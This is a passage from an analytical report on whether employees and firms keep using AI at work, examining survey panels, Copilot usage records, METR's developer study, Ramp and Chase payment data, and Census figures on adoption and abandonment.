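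Tired workers may also look for another job. In the BCG survey, 34% of AI users with brain fry were actively planning to leave their employer, compared with 25% of those without it. If fatigue caused the whole gap, it would account for only about 1.3 of every 100 AI users, because so few had brain fry. Hinds and colleagues found that people who often had to make AI usable were 73% more likely to be job-hunting. That figure seems to compare odds, and raising the odds by 73% would increase a share of 25% to 37%. Hinds and colleagues suggest that some job-hunters have become good at using AI and know that employers value this skill. Those people will keep using AI in their next job.

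Checking AI output less is the hardest of the four responses to see in usage data. If a worker spends 37% of her AI time making the output usable and halves that time, her hours with AI fall by about 18%, but she hands in as many AI-written reports as before. In the Harvard tracker, hours per user fell by about 6% between May and August 2026. The cause could have been tired people using AI for fewer tasks, better tools whose output needed less correcting, or people who had stopped reading what the tools wrote.

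## Whether employees who start using AI keep using it

AI use at work fell between May and August 2026 in the Harvard tracker, but rose slightly in Gallup's surveys of American employees. Gallup has asked employees since mid-2023 how often they use AI in their role. It counts those who use AI at least a few times a year as users, and those who use it at least a few times a week as frequent users. The August 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which carries its latest results.

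| Survey | All users | Frequent users | Daily users | Daily users as a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 21% | 11% | 4% | 19% |
| Second quarter 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | 20% |
| Third quarter 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 22% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 26% |
| First quarter 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 26% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 29% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 30% |

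Total use of AI at work was just below half the workforce in the last quarter of 2025, when Kemp described it as flat in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*. It rose by 4 points in the next quarter, Kemp reported in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and has kept rising since.

The last column shows that daily users' share of all users rose from 19% to 30%, including a rise in the flat quarter. In the technology industry, total use rose only from 76% to 77% that quarter, while frequent use rose from 50% to 57%. The rising daily share is evidence against a general loss of interest as AI becomes familiar. If most people lost interest, daily users would become weekly users and weekly users would become occasional ones, so the daily share would shrink, especially when few newcomers were arriving.

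Like the tracker's figures, Gallup's totals record only net changes, so they can't show how many people stopped using AI. The percentage in the last column can even rise when people stop. In August 2026, 53 of every 100 employees used AI and 16 used it daily, so daily users made up 30% of all users. If 10 of the least frequent users had stopped, that share would have been 37%.

The August result also makes a real summer fall in AI use at work less likely. Gallup's August 2025 survey had 23,068 respondents, recruited by random sampling, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. The Real-Time Population Survey, which supplies the tracker's figures, draws respondents from a commercial online panel and matches them to the population on characteristics such as age and education. Gallup's broad definition of a user could hide a seasonal dip, since someone who stops for the summer still counts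 as using AI a few times a year, but frequent use rose as well. The difference between the two surveys could still be real, because the tracker asks only about generative AI and Gallup asks about AI of any kind.

### Which tasks people use AI for

Bick and colleagues used four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, to find out which parts of their jobs people do with generative AI. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from a government database. Workers picked the tasks they regularly did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones AI regularly helped with.

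In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but the share varied widely by task. It was highest for reading documents for technical information, where 61% of the people who did the task used AI for it. For analysing data to find trends, the share was 58%. Some tasks, such as collecting specimens from patients, had no AI users. By occupation, use ranged from 87% of computer and information research scientists to 5% of animal caretakers.

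Average weekly hours of use among people who use AI for work stayed flat between November 2024 and May 2026. The typical user was therefore not cutting back, though heavy use by newcomers could have offset some decline among earlier users.

Among current users, those who had already been using AI six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning how AI works takes effort only once, after which people can easily apply it to other tasks. However, the comparison leaves out everyone who stopped. If people who had found few uses for AI were more likely to give up, the experienced users who remained would use it for more tasks even if nobody had learned anything.

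Bick and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a second test, which looks at whether a worker's other tasks are ones that people generally do with AI. Workers whose other tasks led them to use AI for 10 percentage points more of those tasks were 5 to 7 points more likely to use it for the task in question. The test assumes that, within a broad occupation, people keen on AI don't end up with more of the tasks that people generally do with it. If learning does carry over from one task to another, someone who pauses probably keeps much of what they learned and can start again easily.

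### The same workers, interviewed again

Gallup surveys many of the same people repeatedly, so its underlying data can identify those who stopped using AI. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) analyses answers from 33,743 workers between 2023 and early 2026, about 63% of whom answered at least twice. The table shows, in rounded figures, what people at each level of use reported the next time they answered. "Never" includes people who use AI once a year or less.

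| First answer | Never at next survey | Occasional at next survey | Frequent at next survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 16% | 8% |
| Occasional | 18% | 55% | 28% |
| Frequent | 7% | 16% | 77% |

About 93% of frequent users and more than 80% of occasional users were still using AI at the next survey. Occasional users were more likely to become frequent users than to stop, which is the opposite of what we would expect if use declined as the novelty wore off.

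Nearly a quarter of frequent users had cut back or stopped by the next survey. Of all 46,067 pairs of consecutive answers, 13.5% showed someone starting to use AI and 5.5% showed someone stopping. Roughly 55% of the first answers came from non-users, so the 5.5% means that about 12% of users had apparently stopped by the next survey. Gallup's steadily rising totals don't show this.

Makridis calculates that figure by pooling yearly and quarterly gaps between surveys, so it is not a quarterly leaving rate. Gallup asked about AI once a year until 2025 and every quarter after that. The net gain of 8 workers in every 100 between surveys is larger than any quarterly rise in Gallup's published totals. That suggests the yearly gaps strongly affect the pooled results, or that people who stay in the panel take up AI faster than others.

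Some of the employees counted as having stopped using AI probably hadn't. An employee who uses AI twice a year might choose "a few times a year" in one survey and "once a year" in the next, and would then count as having stopped. Gallup also defines AI loosely, as a computer doing or enhancing a task that a person normally performs, so someone might include a spelling checker in one survey and leave it out of the next. On the other hand, the data exclude people who dropped out of the panel, and they may have been less interested in AI.

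Computer records show a similar pattern. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' activity, found that 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next, but only 2% reached a stage where AI was a consistent part of their work. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) cites both figures.

Applying an 18% loss four times to estimate how many users leave in a year would almost certainly overstate the number. The resulting figure of 45% remaining assumes that nobody comes back and that long-standing users are as likely to leave as new ones. In Makridis's data, about a quarter of the "never" group were using AI at the next survey. Some must have been returning users, though the analysis doesn't separate them from first-time users.

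### Six months of Copilot records

A randomised experiment at 66 large firms shows how often workers pause their use of AI. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers between September 2023 and October 2024. A lottery gave half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The researchers used Microsoft's records to track its use for about six months.

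Weekly use peaked at 55% when workers first got access, then fell by about a third and held steady at around 37% in the last two months. The decline looks like the novelty wearing off. Dillon and colleagues attribute the early peak to curiosity and to training sessions that some firms ran.

The workers who made up the 37% changed from week to week. Only 1.6% of workers used Copilot every week, far fewer than if the same people had made up the 37% each time. The median worker used it in 39% of weeks, and 10% never used it. Most workers used it in some weeks but not others, so a survey about the past week or two would have missed many of them. Dillon and colleagues don't report how many people stopped for good.

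Use varied widely between firms, although all of them had volunteered. At the firm with the lowest use, workers with access used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks on average, compared with 75% at the firm with the highest. The firm someone worked for explained 26% of the variation in use, while the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12% and the industry less than 5%. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on 56 firms, gives a similar average, with 38% of workers using Copilot in a given week.

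These figures describe an early version of Copilot, so the 37% is a poor guide to how many people would use a current assistant. The pattern of early decline followed by frequent pauses is more likely to apply to current assistants. The records also cover only Copilot, so a worker who switched to ChatGPT would appear to have stopped using AI. Firms may have picked enthusiasts for the trial, which would make use look more persistent than it would be across a whole workforce.

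*Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), a later study of Copilot, reports that scientific staff rated the assistant as more useful in a second survey than in the first, while administrative staff's ratings stayed positive. However, a survey of users provides little information about people who have stopped using it.

How regularly people use a tool affects its economic value. In the Copilot experiment, using it in at least half the weeks cut time spent on email by 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. The average saving across everyone with access was only 1.3 hours. Multiplying the first figure by the number of licences would overstate the total time saved nearly threefold.

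Savings like these may not show up in economic statistics. Dillon and colleagues cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard on Danish workers in occupations where ChatGPT could help, 41% of whom had used it at work by the end of 2023. The follow-up study found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Many people can keep using a tool without visibly changing the economy much, at least in the tool's first years.

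### Developers who won't work without AI

Some of the strongest evidence that people keep using AI comes from an experiment that went wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wanted to measure how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. Fortune reported that for its first study, in early 2025, METR recruited 16 developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could do with AI. Those tasks took 19% longer.

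METR (2026) tried the study again in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. This time, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

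A rival explanation is that METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who turned it down may have had better-paid work. METR thinks the lower rate probably contributed, but that developers turned it down mainly because they now expected more from AI. The comments support METR's view, since a developer who was unhappy only with the pay would have had no reason to hold back particular tasks.

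The refusals also made the measured time savings unreliable. In the second study, AI appeared to cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. The distortion could be large. For example, if a developer had ten tasks, and AI would cut two of them from 20 hours to 2 but make no difference to the other eight, AI would save her 36 hours. If she held back those two tasks, the experiment would show no saving.

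The refusals suggest that some heavy users are very unlikely to quit. But those who refused were experienced programmers using the tools that had improved most, so their attachment is weak evidence of whether a hospital clerk or a salesperson would keep using AI. METR also thinks the refusals affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

The refusals are weaker evidence for forecasting productivity. METR warns that developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable. People may also refuse to give up AI because it makes work easier or more pleasant, even if the work goes no faster. One developer from the first study hesitated to join the second because "I really like using AI!"

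### Managers and fit with the work

Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* uses a February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees to compare those at organisations that make AI available to them.

| Statement | Frequent users among employees who strongly agree | Frequent users among other employees |
|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with the systems and processes I use | 88% | 55% |
| My manager actively supports using AI | 78% | 44% |
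| My organisation supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
| My organisation has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

The differences are large, but they don't show that better management would produce the same gains. Someone who has already found AI useful is more likely to say that it fits their work, and a manager may support AI because the team already uses it. Makridis similarly found that workers who said their organisation had a clear plan for AI were 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after allowing for differences such as age and education. This result has the same weakness, because colleagues at the same firm can disagree about whether it has a plan, and someone who uses AI every day is more likely to know about the plan.

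The Copilot records are better evidence that the employer matters, because they don't rely on employees' opinions. The gap between firms was too large for industry or individual work habits to explain. Training and management could plausibly account for it, but Dillon and colleagues couldn't observe either.

Organisational support seemed to matter much less among Italian software developers. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026) surveyed 154 of them at small and medium-sized firms. The expectation that AI would improve their work was the strongest predictor of whether they intended to keep using it. Enjoyment was also a predictor, but organisational support had no significant effect. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect, and the survey measured intentions rather than actual use, but the result makes sense for developers who can judge for themselves whether the code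 works.

The reasons people give for not using AI help reconcile these findings. In Kemp's survey, 39% of non-users at organisations with AI didn't believe it could help with their work, compared with 22% of infrequent users. Ethical objections were also more common among non-users (43%) than infrequent users (25%). Worries about privacy, security and compliance were nearly as common among infrequent users (38%) as among non-users (43%). A manager can settle a privacy worry by explaining what the rules allow, but can't make AI useful for a job it doesn't suit by encouraging people to use it.

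From ratings of generative AI's capabilities, Bick and colleagues calculated that 54% of receptionists and information clerks would use it, but only 8% did. They suggest that fixed procedures, confidential information and weak incentives discourage clerical workers from using AI. Senior people have more freedom to change how they work, and perhaps more tasks that suit AI. Gallup found that 51% of leaders used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 26% of employees without management duties.

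People who use AI for many things are probably less likely to give it up. Kemp reported in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that 45% of those who used AI for one or two purposes said it had improved their productivity, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Enthusiasts look for more uses, so variety may be as much a result of satisfaction as a cause. Either way, an employee who uses AI only to tidy up emails can drop it after a few bad drafts more easily than a colleague with seven uses, who would have to change most of her working day.

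### The missing retention curve

No public dataset yet shows what share of the employees who started using AI at work in a given month were still using it a year or two later. Makridis comes closest, but pools people who had just started with people who had used AI for years. The analysis also doesn't separate people who changed jobs from people who became disappointed with AI. Gallup's data on why people don't use AI similarly combines those who quit with those who never tried it.

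Suppliers' records are much more precise, but they usually don't show whether individual employees keep using AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) tracks the number of active ChatGPT Enterprise users at each organisation week by week, but not whether they are the same people. It also leaves out personal accounts, which some employees may have switched to. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) classifies about 5.5 million Copilot conversations and finds a shift from looking up information towards writing and communication. People may have changed how they used Copilot, or those who mainly looked things up may have stopped using it.

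Microsoft already collects the data needed to plot a retention curve for Copilot. According to *Adoption Telemetry*, its reports for customers define a habitual user as someone who used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. A firm could count how many of its habitual users in spring were still habitual users in autumn. It would have to ask the others whether they had stopped using AI or switched to another assistant.

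Gallup repeatedly surveys the same people about burnout and AI use, so its data could also help show whether tired users quit. Makridis found that frequent users at organisations without a clear AI plan reported more burnout than people who rarely or never used AI, by 0.115 standard deviations. The gap shrank to about 0.05 when Makridis compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. Makridis treated burnout as a possible result of AI use and didn't report whether burnt-out users were less likely to be using AI at the next survey.

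## Whether firms that buy AI keep it

Banks record the date of every payment a firm makes for AI, so they can see when the payments stop. These records miss free tools and AI built into other software, but they don't depend on what a manager remembers or is willing to admit.

JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) follows payments by 4.6 million small American firms with Chase accounts from 2019 to 2025. In this study, an adopter is a firm that has ever paid for an AI service, and a user is one that paid during a given period. By December 2025, 17.7% of the firms were adopters, up from 8.3% at the end of 2023. JPMorganChase published only the share of adopters, not users, so readers can't calculate how many firms had stopped paying or were taking a break.

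The 17.7% almost matches the 17.8% of firms that the Census Bureau found using AI at about the same time, but this is mostly a coincidence. The Census figure leaves out firms that have quit, includes firms that use free tools, and covers only businesses with employees. In the Chase data, 26.1% of businesses with employees had paid for AI at some point. If the two sources covered the same firms and tools, about three in ten or more of those adopters would have stopped. But the Chase data count more than 500 tools, including marketing software that a shop owner may not think of as AI, so the gap between 26.1% and 17.8% is a poor estimate of how many firms quit.

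JPMorganChase also sorts each year's paying firms into consistent and sporadic users. A firm is consistent if it paid for AI in at least half of the months observed that year, or if its AI spending for the year was in the top tenth. Consistent users made up about 60% of paying firms in 2019–2021, about 55% in 2022 and 2023, and about 64% in 2025.

The study attributes the dip to newcomers trying out generative AI, and the recovery to firms moving from experiments to regular use. That is plausible, but the way the ratio is calculated could also produce some of this pattern. A firm that first subscribes in September and never cancels still counts as sporadic that year, because it has paid in only four months out of twelve. Firms that had started within the year fell from about 46% of all adopters at the end of 2023 to 34% at the end of 2025.

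The ratio of consistent to sporadic users can also rise because firms quit. Suppose 220 firms pay for AI, 120 consistently and 100 sporadically. If 33 of the sporadic users quit and nothing else changes, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.8.

A second measure gives stronger evidence that firms keep AI. The share of firms using generative AI that made at least 12 payments in a year rose from 4% to 30% by 2025. The measure is imperfect, because a firm that held three monthly subscriptions for four months would count, while one that subscribed in February and kept paying, or paid for the year in advance, would not. But such a large rise is unlikely unless many more firms were paying month after month.

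Spending has also grown among earlier adopters. Firms that first paid for AI in 2019 increased their median spending from about $50 a month to about $90 by 2025, and those that started in 2024 rose from $20 to $29. The median for all paying firms fell from about $80 in 2022 to about $30 in 2025, but much of that fall came from newcomers buying cheap subscriptions. The lower median doesn't by itself show that firms were losing interest.

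As with OpenAI's figures for new ChatGPT users, it matters whether firms that stopped paying were counted as zeros. The study doesn't specify this, but if they were, a median of $90 would mean that more than half of the 2019 group was still paying six years later.

### Cancelling a supplier

Ramp can see which AI companies its customers pay because they pay their bills through its cards and software. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Ramp, 2026) reported that about 4% of OpenAI's business customers cancelled each month, and that Anthropic's rate was nearly the same. If that rate held for a year and nobody came back, each company would lose about 39% of the customers it started with.

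The 4% is vendor churn, the share of customers who cancel one supplier, even if they keep using AI from another. The same post reported that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Combined with the post's other figures for January 2026, this gives a rough breakdown of the businesses on Ramp.

| Paid in January 2026 | Share of businesses |
|---|---|
| Both OpenAI and Anthropic | 16% |
| OpenAI but not Anthropic | About 20% |
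| Anthropic but not OpenAI | About 4% |
| Only other AI suppliers | About 7% |
| No AI supplier | 53% |

If firms that cancel Anthropic are like its other customers, about four in five of them still pay OpenAI. On the same assumption, firms that cancel OpenAI are less likely to still pay Anthropic, because only about 45% of OpenAI's customers paid both companies.

The table allows a rough guess at how many firms stop paying for AI altogether. About 24% of businesses paid one of the two companies but not the other. If 4% of them cancelled in a month and bought nothing else, about 1% of all businesses would stop paying, or about 2% of those that had been paying for AI. Over a year, that would be roughly a fifth of paying firms. The true figure is lower if some of them move to another supplier or return after a few months, and higher if firms with one supplier are more likely to cancel than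 firms with two, which seems likely. Some of the firms that stop paying will have switched to free tools or gone out of business.

The share of businesses paying both OpenAI and Anthropic doubled in a year, from 8% to 16%, which is evidence that businesses were adding Anthropic rather than replacing OpenAI with it. Ramp drew the same conclusion from the fact that OpenAI's churn was no higher than Anthropic's, but this is weaker evidence because firms could still have been switching. OpenAI had about twice as many customers, so a 4% loss came to about 1.5 in every 100 businesses, and some of those firms could have contributed to the 2.8-point growth in Anthropic's share that month.

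Three months later, OpenAI appeared to lose customers without firms giving up AI. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reported that OpenAI's share of businesses on Ramp fell by 2.9 points to 32.3% in April, while the share paying for any AI rose by 0.2 points to 50.6%. But OpenAI's loss is uncertain. Ramp changed its method in June to capture more large contracts, and its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) put OpenAI at 39.5% in May, down 0.1 points from April. The new method therefore puts OpenAI's April share at about 39.6%, seven points higher than VentureBeat reported.

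*How Organizations Use AI*, which draws on OpenAI's own records, found that organisations that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 generated nearly four times as many output tokens in March 2026 as in June 2025. Total output across all customers grew sevenfold, so about half of the growth came from these organisations.

Those records include an organisation only while its workspace is active. If the fourfold rise is the total for all firms that had adopted by June 2025, it already accounts for cancellations, because a firm that left would add nothing to it. If 30 out of 100 equally heavy users had cancelled, the other 70 would each have had to use 5.7 times as much to produce that rise. The study doesn't report how many cancelled. Output also accelerated in early 2026 in every cohort at once, however long its members had been customers, so the cause was probably something that affected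 all of them, such as a better model. Longer answers would also raise the token count.

### Abandoned projects

Some of the best-known figures on firms giving up AI count projects. A company can cancel a project without cancelling its other AI tools.

S&P Global, a financial information company, found in 2025 that the share of companies abandoning most of their generative AI pilot projects had risen from 17% to 42% in a year, according to a news summary by AllMind AI. Because the figure measures companies rather than projects, a company that dropped six of its ten pilots and put the other four into daily use counts the same as one that dropped its only pilot. The figure can also rise because companies try more ideas. A company that kept its only pilot in the first year, then ran ten in the second and kept four, would join the 42% in the year it added four AI systems.

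*The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, is the source of both the claim that 95% of corporate AI projects fail and the finding that employees at more than 90% of companies used personal AI accounts. The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. They counted an AI tool built for a specific task as successful only if people credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that staff used every day might not count.

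Of the organisations in the study, 60% had looked into task-specific AI tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into production. The 95% includes the 40% that never looked into such a tool, so it isn't a failure rate for pilots either. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to production. About 40% of organisations had deployed general-purpose chatbots. The sample was small and drawn partly from conference audiences, so neither deployment rate is very reliable.

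Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicted in 2024 that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof-of-concept stage by the end of 2025. In 2025 it predicted that they would cancel more than 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027. Checking either prediction would require a list of projects compiled as they started, and the second deadline is still a year away. Even if both predictions were right, AI would be doing unusually badly only if companies cancelled far fewer of their other software projects.

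An insurer might spend six months building its own claims assistant, find that it misreads handwritten forms, cancel it and buy 500 ChatGPT subscriptions instead. A survey of projects would count this as an abandonment, while payment records would show a new AI customer. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila's classification would treat it as an early exit from one system and the adoption of another.

Cancelled pilots matter to a forecaster who treats every pilot as a future deployment, or who expects custom systems to bring gains soon after firms start building them. A survey can separate a failed trial from the loss of a working system only if it asks when the project ended. *To Build or Not to Build* (2026) asked people who commission, design, build or monitor AI systems at what stage their organisations had abandoned a project, and why. It also asked about projects that continued even though the respondent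 thought the organisation should have dropped them. A simple count of surviving projects would include those as successes.

The share of businesses on Ramp that pay for AI rose from 41% in May 2025 to 50.4% in March 2026, which none of the figures above would lead us to expect. If 42% of companies had given up AI in 2025, the share paying for it should have dropped sharply.

### The declines announced in 2025

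At least four times in 2025, economists or journalists reported that business use of AI had stopped growing or was falling.

| Announcement | Figure at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, May | 41% of businesses, no longer rising | 43.3% in July and 44.5% in August |
| Census Bureau, summer | Large firms down from about 13.5% to 12% | All firms at about 10% by autumn, up from 8.4% in August; new question from November |
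| *The Economist*, November | About 11% of workers at firms using AI, down a point | No comparable figure, because the question changed |
| Ramp, November (published in December) | 45% of businesses, unchanged | 46.6% in December and 50.4% in March |

*Corporate AI adoption may be leveling off, according to Ramp data* (2025) reported that Ramp's figure for corporate AI adoption had stalled at 41% in May after nearly ten months of growth. Mousicos (2025), in *New Research Reveals Corporate AI Adoption May Be Leveling Off*, suggested that firms that had seen no results from AI might be getting frustrated. In June, the figure reportedly fell by 0.5 points.

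By August, growth had resumed and the recorded fall had shrunk. In *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*, Ramp economist Kharazian (2025) explained that the company had updated the model it uses to identify AI spending. The old version had missed some newer subscriptions and some payments for API access, which lets a firm's own software call an AI model. A firm that switched from an old AI product to a new one could therefore have looked as if it had stopped paying. The following month's figure was 44.5%, according to Ramp's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* (2025).

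The share of all firms using AI also fell that summer in the Census Bureau's survey, from 9.3% to 8.4%, as Kharazian noted. The fall among firms with at least 250 employees drew headlines such as Gizmodo's *AI Use at Large Companies Is in Decline, Census Bureau Says*. But Kobie, in *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*, pointed out that in the same survey the share of all firms expecting to use AI within six months had risen from 9.2% to 13.7%.

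The drop among large firms may have been partly chance. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million firms over 12 weeks and doesn't give large firms a better chance of selection. If they make up 0.9% of the sample, as they do of all American firms, the sample includes about 10,800 of them. At a response rate of 10% to 16%, about 1,100 to 1,700 would answer in each 12-week cycle. With that many responses, the 95% margin of error on a change between two cycles is 2 to 3 points, which is larger than the drop of about 1.5 points. The true margin is smaller because many of the same firms answer in successive cycles, so the drop may still have been real.

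Any dip across all firms was short. The overall share using AI had climbed to about 10% by late 2025, before the Bureau changed its question. In a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) found that this share grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year before the change, despite slowing in the second quarter of 2025.

That November, *The Economist* used the Census answers, weighted by employment, to report that the share of Americans working at firms that used AI had fallen by about a percentage point, to 11%. Large firms again accounted for much of the fall. This could have been the start of a lasting decline, but the series ended there because the Bureau replaced the question the same month.

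The old question asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". Some respondents answered no because they didn't think of their business as a producer of goods or services, according to Census documents quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026). Others used AI for hiring or accounting and didn't think it counted. Such a question can miss a lot of AI use. Among European firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

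Under the old wording, a firm could also appear to have stopped using AI when it had only changed what it used AI for. A furniture maker that stopped using AI to design chairs and started using it to write advertisements would have changed its answer from yes to no, even if its staff spent more hours using AI than before.

The new wording immediately raised the overall share of firms using AI from 10% to 17%, and by early May 2026 it was 19.8%. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones.

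In May, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, three times the 12% from the summer before. Much of the difference must come from the question's new wording. If it raised the large firms' figure by the same proportion as everyone else's, their 12% would have become about 20%. The effect may have been bigger for large firms because they have more departments outside production, but it would have to be nearly twice as big to explain the whole increase.

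The last of the four announcements, Ramp's December post *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025), reported that the share of businesses paying for AI had held at 45% in November, with small declines in finance and technology. Three weeks earlier, a post about October's figures was titled *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). In the December post, Kharazian asked whether the bubble was popping and said he wasn't "calling it yet". He thought growth would need either better models or firms learning from early adopters what AI was good for. Gallup's figures for employees were also almost flat that quarter.

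Growth resumed before there was time to test his explanation. Ramp reported that the share rose by 1.6 points to 46.6% in December, the largest monthly increase since April. Finance, one of the two sectors that had slipped, gained the most, rising three points. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) put the share at 50.4% in March.

On the rough estimate above, about 1% of businesses might stop paying for AI in a typical month. Growth can therefore stall when sign-ups slow for a few weeks, even if firms are leaving at the usual rate.

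### Reading the rise across a change of method

Ramp introduced a new method in June 2026. By that method, 55.2% of businesses paid for AI in August and 55.9% in September (Ramp, 2026), and the latest figure is 56.8% (Ramp Economics Lab, 2026). Comparing these figures with the 50.6% for April could exaggerate growth, because the old method missed some payments that the new one catches.

The 12-point rise is unlikely to come from splicing two series together, because the old and new methods give almost the same figure for September 2025. By the new method, the September 2026 figure was 12.1 points higher than a year earlier, which implies 43.8% in September 2025. The old series implies 43.9% for that month.

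The rise could partly come from a change in who uses Ramp. The index covered about 30,000 companies in mid-2025 and covers more than 85,000 now, and it doesn't follow a fixed group. If the new customers were keener on AI, the share would rise even if no existing customer changed its behaviour. Ramp acknowledges that its customers are more comfortable with technology than typical American firms, so the Census Bureau's figure of about 20% is a better guide to use across the economy.

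Growth has slowed since the spring. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (August 2026) argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining fewer new customers and would have to rely more on existing ones, some of whom were reaching the limit of what they would pay. In July, Anthropic's most expensive model accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from the company. But a firm that picks a cheaper model may use AI just as much.

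Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), published in September, reported that monthly AI spending per employee among Ramp's top 1% of spenders fell by 9.7%, from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, and warned that late payments might change the result. Ramp's index now gives $8,568 for August, which is higher than the July figure in that post.

In every case with a comparable later figure, growth followed the announced decline, and two of the falls Ramp reported shrank or disappeared when more data came in. These reversals are a good reason to wait for several months of figures, and preferably a second source, before lowering a forecast. Future declines may not all reverse, because there will eventually be too few new adopters to offset cancellations. For now, many businesses could still start using AI, since Ramp's own index was well short of 60% when Ramp wrote in June that the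 share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%".

### Narrow use and plans to stop

Most firms that use AI do so in only a few parts of the business. The Census Bureau surveyed firms about 15 business functions between November 2025 and January 2026, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of those using AI used it in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common at 52%, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. When asked which tasks workers did with generative AI, 65% of firms named three or fewer. Writing and editing was the most common at 85%, ahead of searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

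In the Chase data, 72% of the small firms that paid for AI in 2025 paid for just one service, down from 89% in 2019. The share paying for three or more rose from under 1% to 9% over the same period.

Narrow use probably makes quitting easier, because a firm that uses AI only to polish its advertisements can drop it without reorganising anything. It also limits how much the economy loses when the firm quits. But counting the functions in which a firm uses AI makes small firms look less committed than they are. A plumber with two employees may have only three or four significant functions, and using AI in three of them would be a thorough adoption.

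Firms and their workers don't always adopt AI together. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Some firms had only the first kind of use, and some had only the second. If a firm cancels its customer chatbot, its staff may still use their own AI assistants to write emails. Among firms that had handed tasks over to AI entirely, 71% had done so for only a small number of tasks, according to the paper's summary, so most of them could probably give those tasks back to people without much disruption.

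The nearest thing to a Census estimate of how many firms stop using AI is nearly three years old and measures firms' intentions. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) compared the AI use that firms reported between September 2023 and February 2024 with the use they expected in six months' time.

| Firms using AI at the time | Share |
|---|---|
| Expected to be using it in six months | 67.9% |
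| Did not expect to be using it | 14.5% |
| Did not know | 17.6% |

Bonney and colleagues concluded that about one in seven firms using AI, and possibly more, might give it up. The share would have been nearly one in three if all the firms that didn't know whether they would keep using it had also stopped. But firms don't always do what they expect, and the question still had its old wording, which covered only the use of AI to produce goods or services. A firm that expected to stop could have been planning to use AI for something else.

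Even if the figure did forecast quitting, AI use could still grow rapidly. Few firms used AI at the time, so those planning to stop made up only 0.7% of all firms, while 2.8% planned to start. Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 5.4% in February 2024 to about 10% in late 2025. The same leaving rate would matter more now that more firms use AI. If 20% of firms used it and one in seven of them stopped, almost 3% of all firms would have to start using it to keep the total level.

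The firms that planned to stop were also smaller, averaging 22 employees compared with 34 for all AI users. They made up 14.5% of AI-using firms but employed only about 9% of those firms' workers. If firms that quit are still mostly small, the share of firms that quit will overstate the share of workers affected.

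## AI that runs without a willing user

A worker who is tired of AI can stop opening a chatbot, but she can't stop the AI that answers her employer's customer emails. How much fatigue slows deployment therefore depends on how much AI use still starts with someone choosing to open a tool. AI reaches work by four main routes, and who can end its use depends on the route.

| Route | Example | What abandonment looks like | Who decides |
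|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot the worker chooses | A lawyer drafts a letter with ChatGPT | She stops opening it | The worker |
| AI built into existing software | A spreadsheet suggests formulas | People ignore the feature or switch it off | The worker, the IT department or the supplier |
| Use the employer requires | A company expects its engineers to code with AI | Staff fake their use or leave, or the company drops the rule | Mostly management |
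| AI running in the background | A bot answers customers' emails | The firm turns it off, often after complaints | Management, under pressure from customers |

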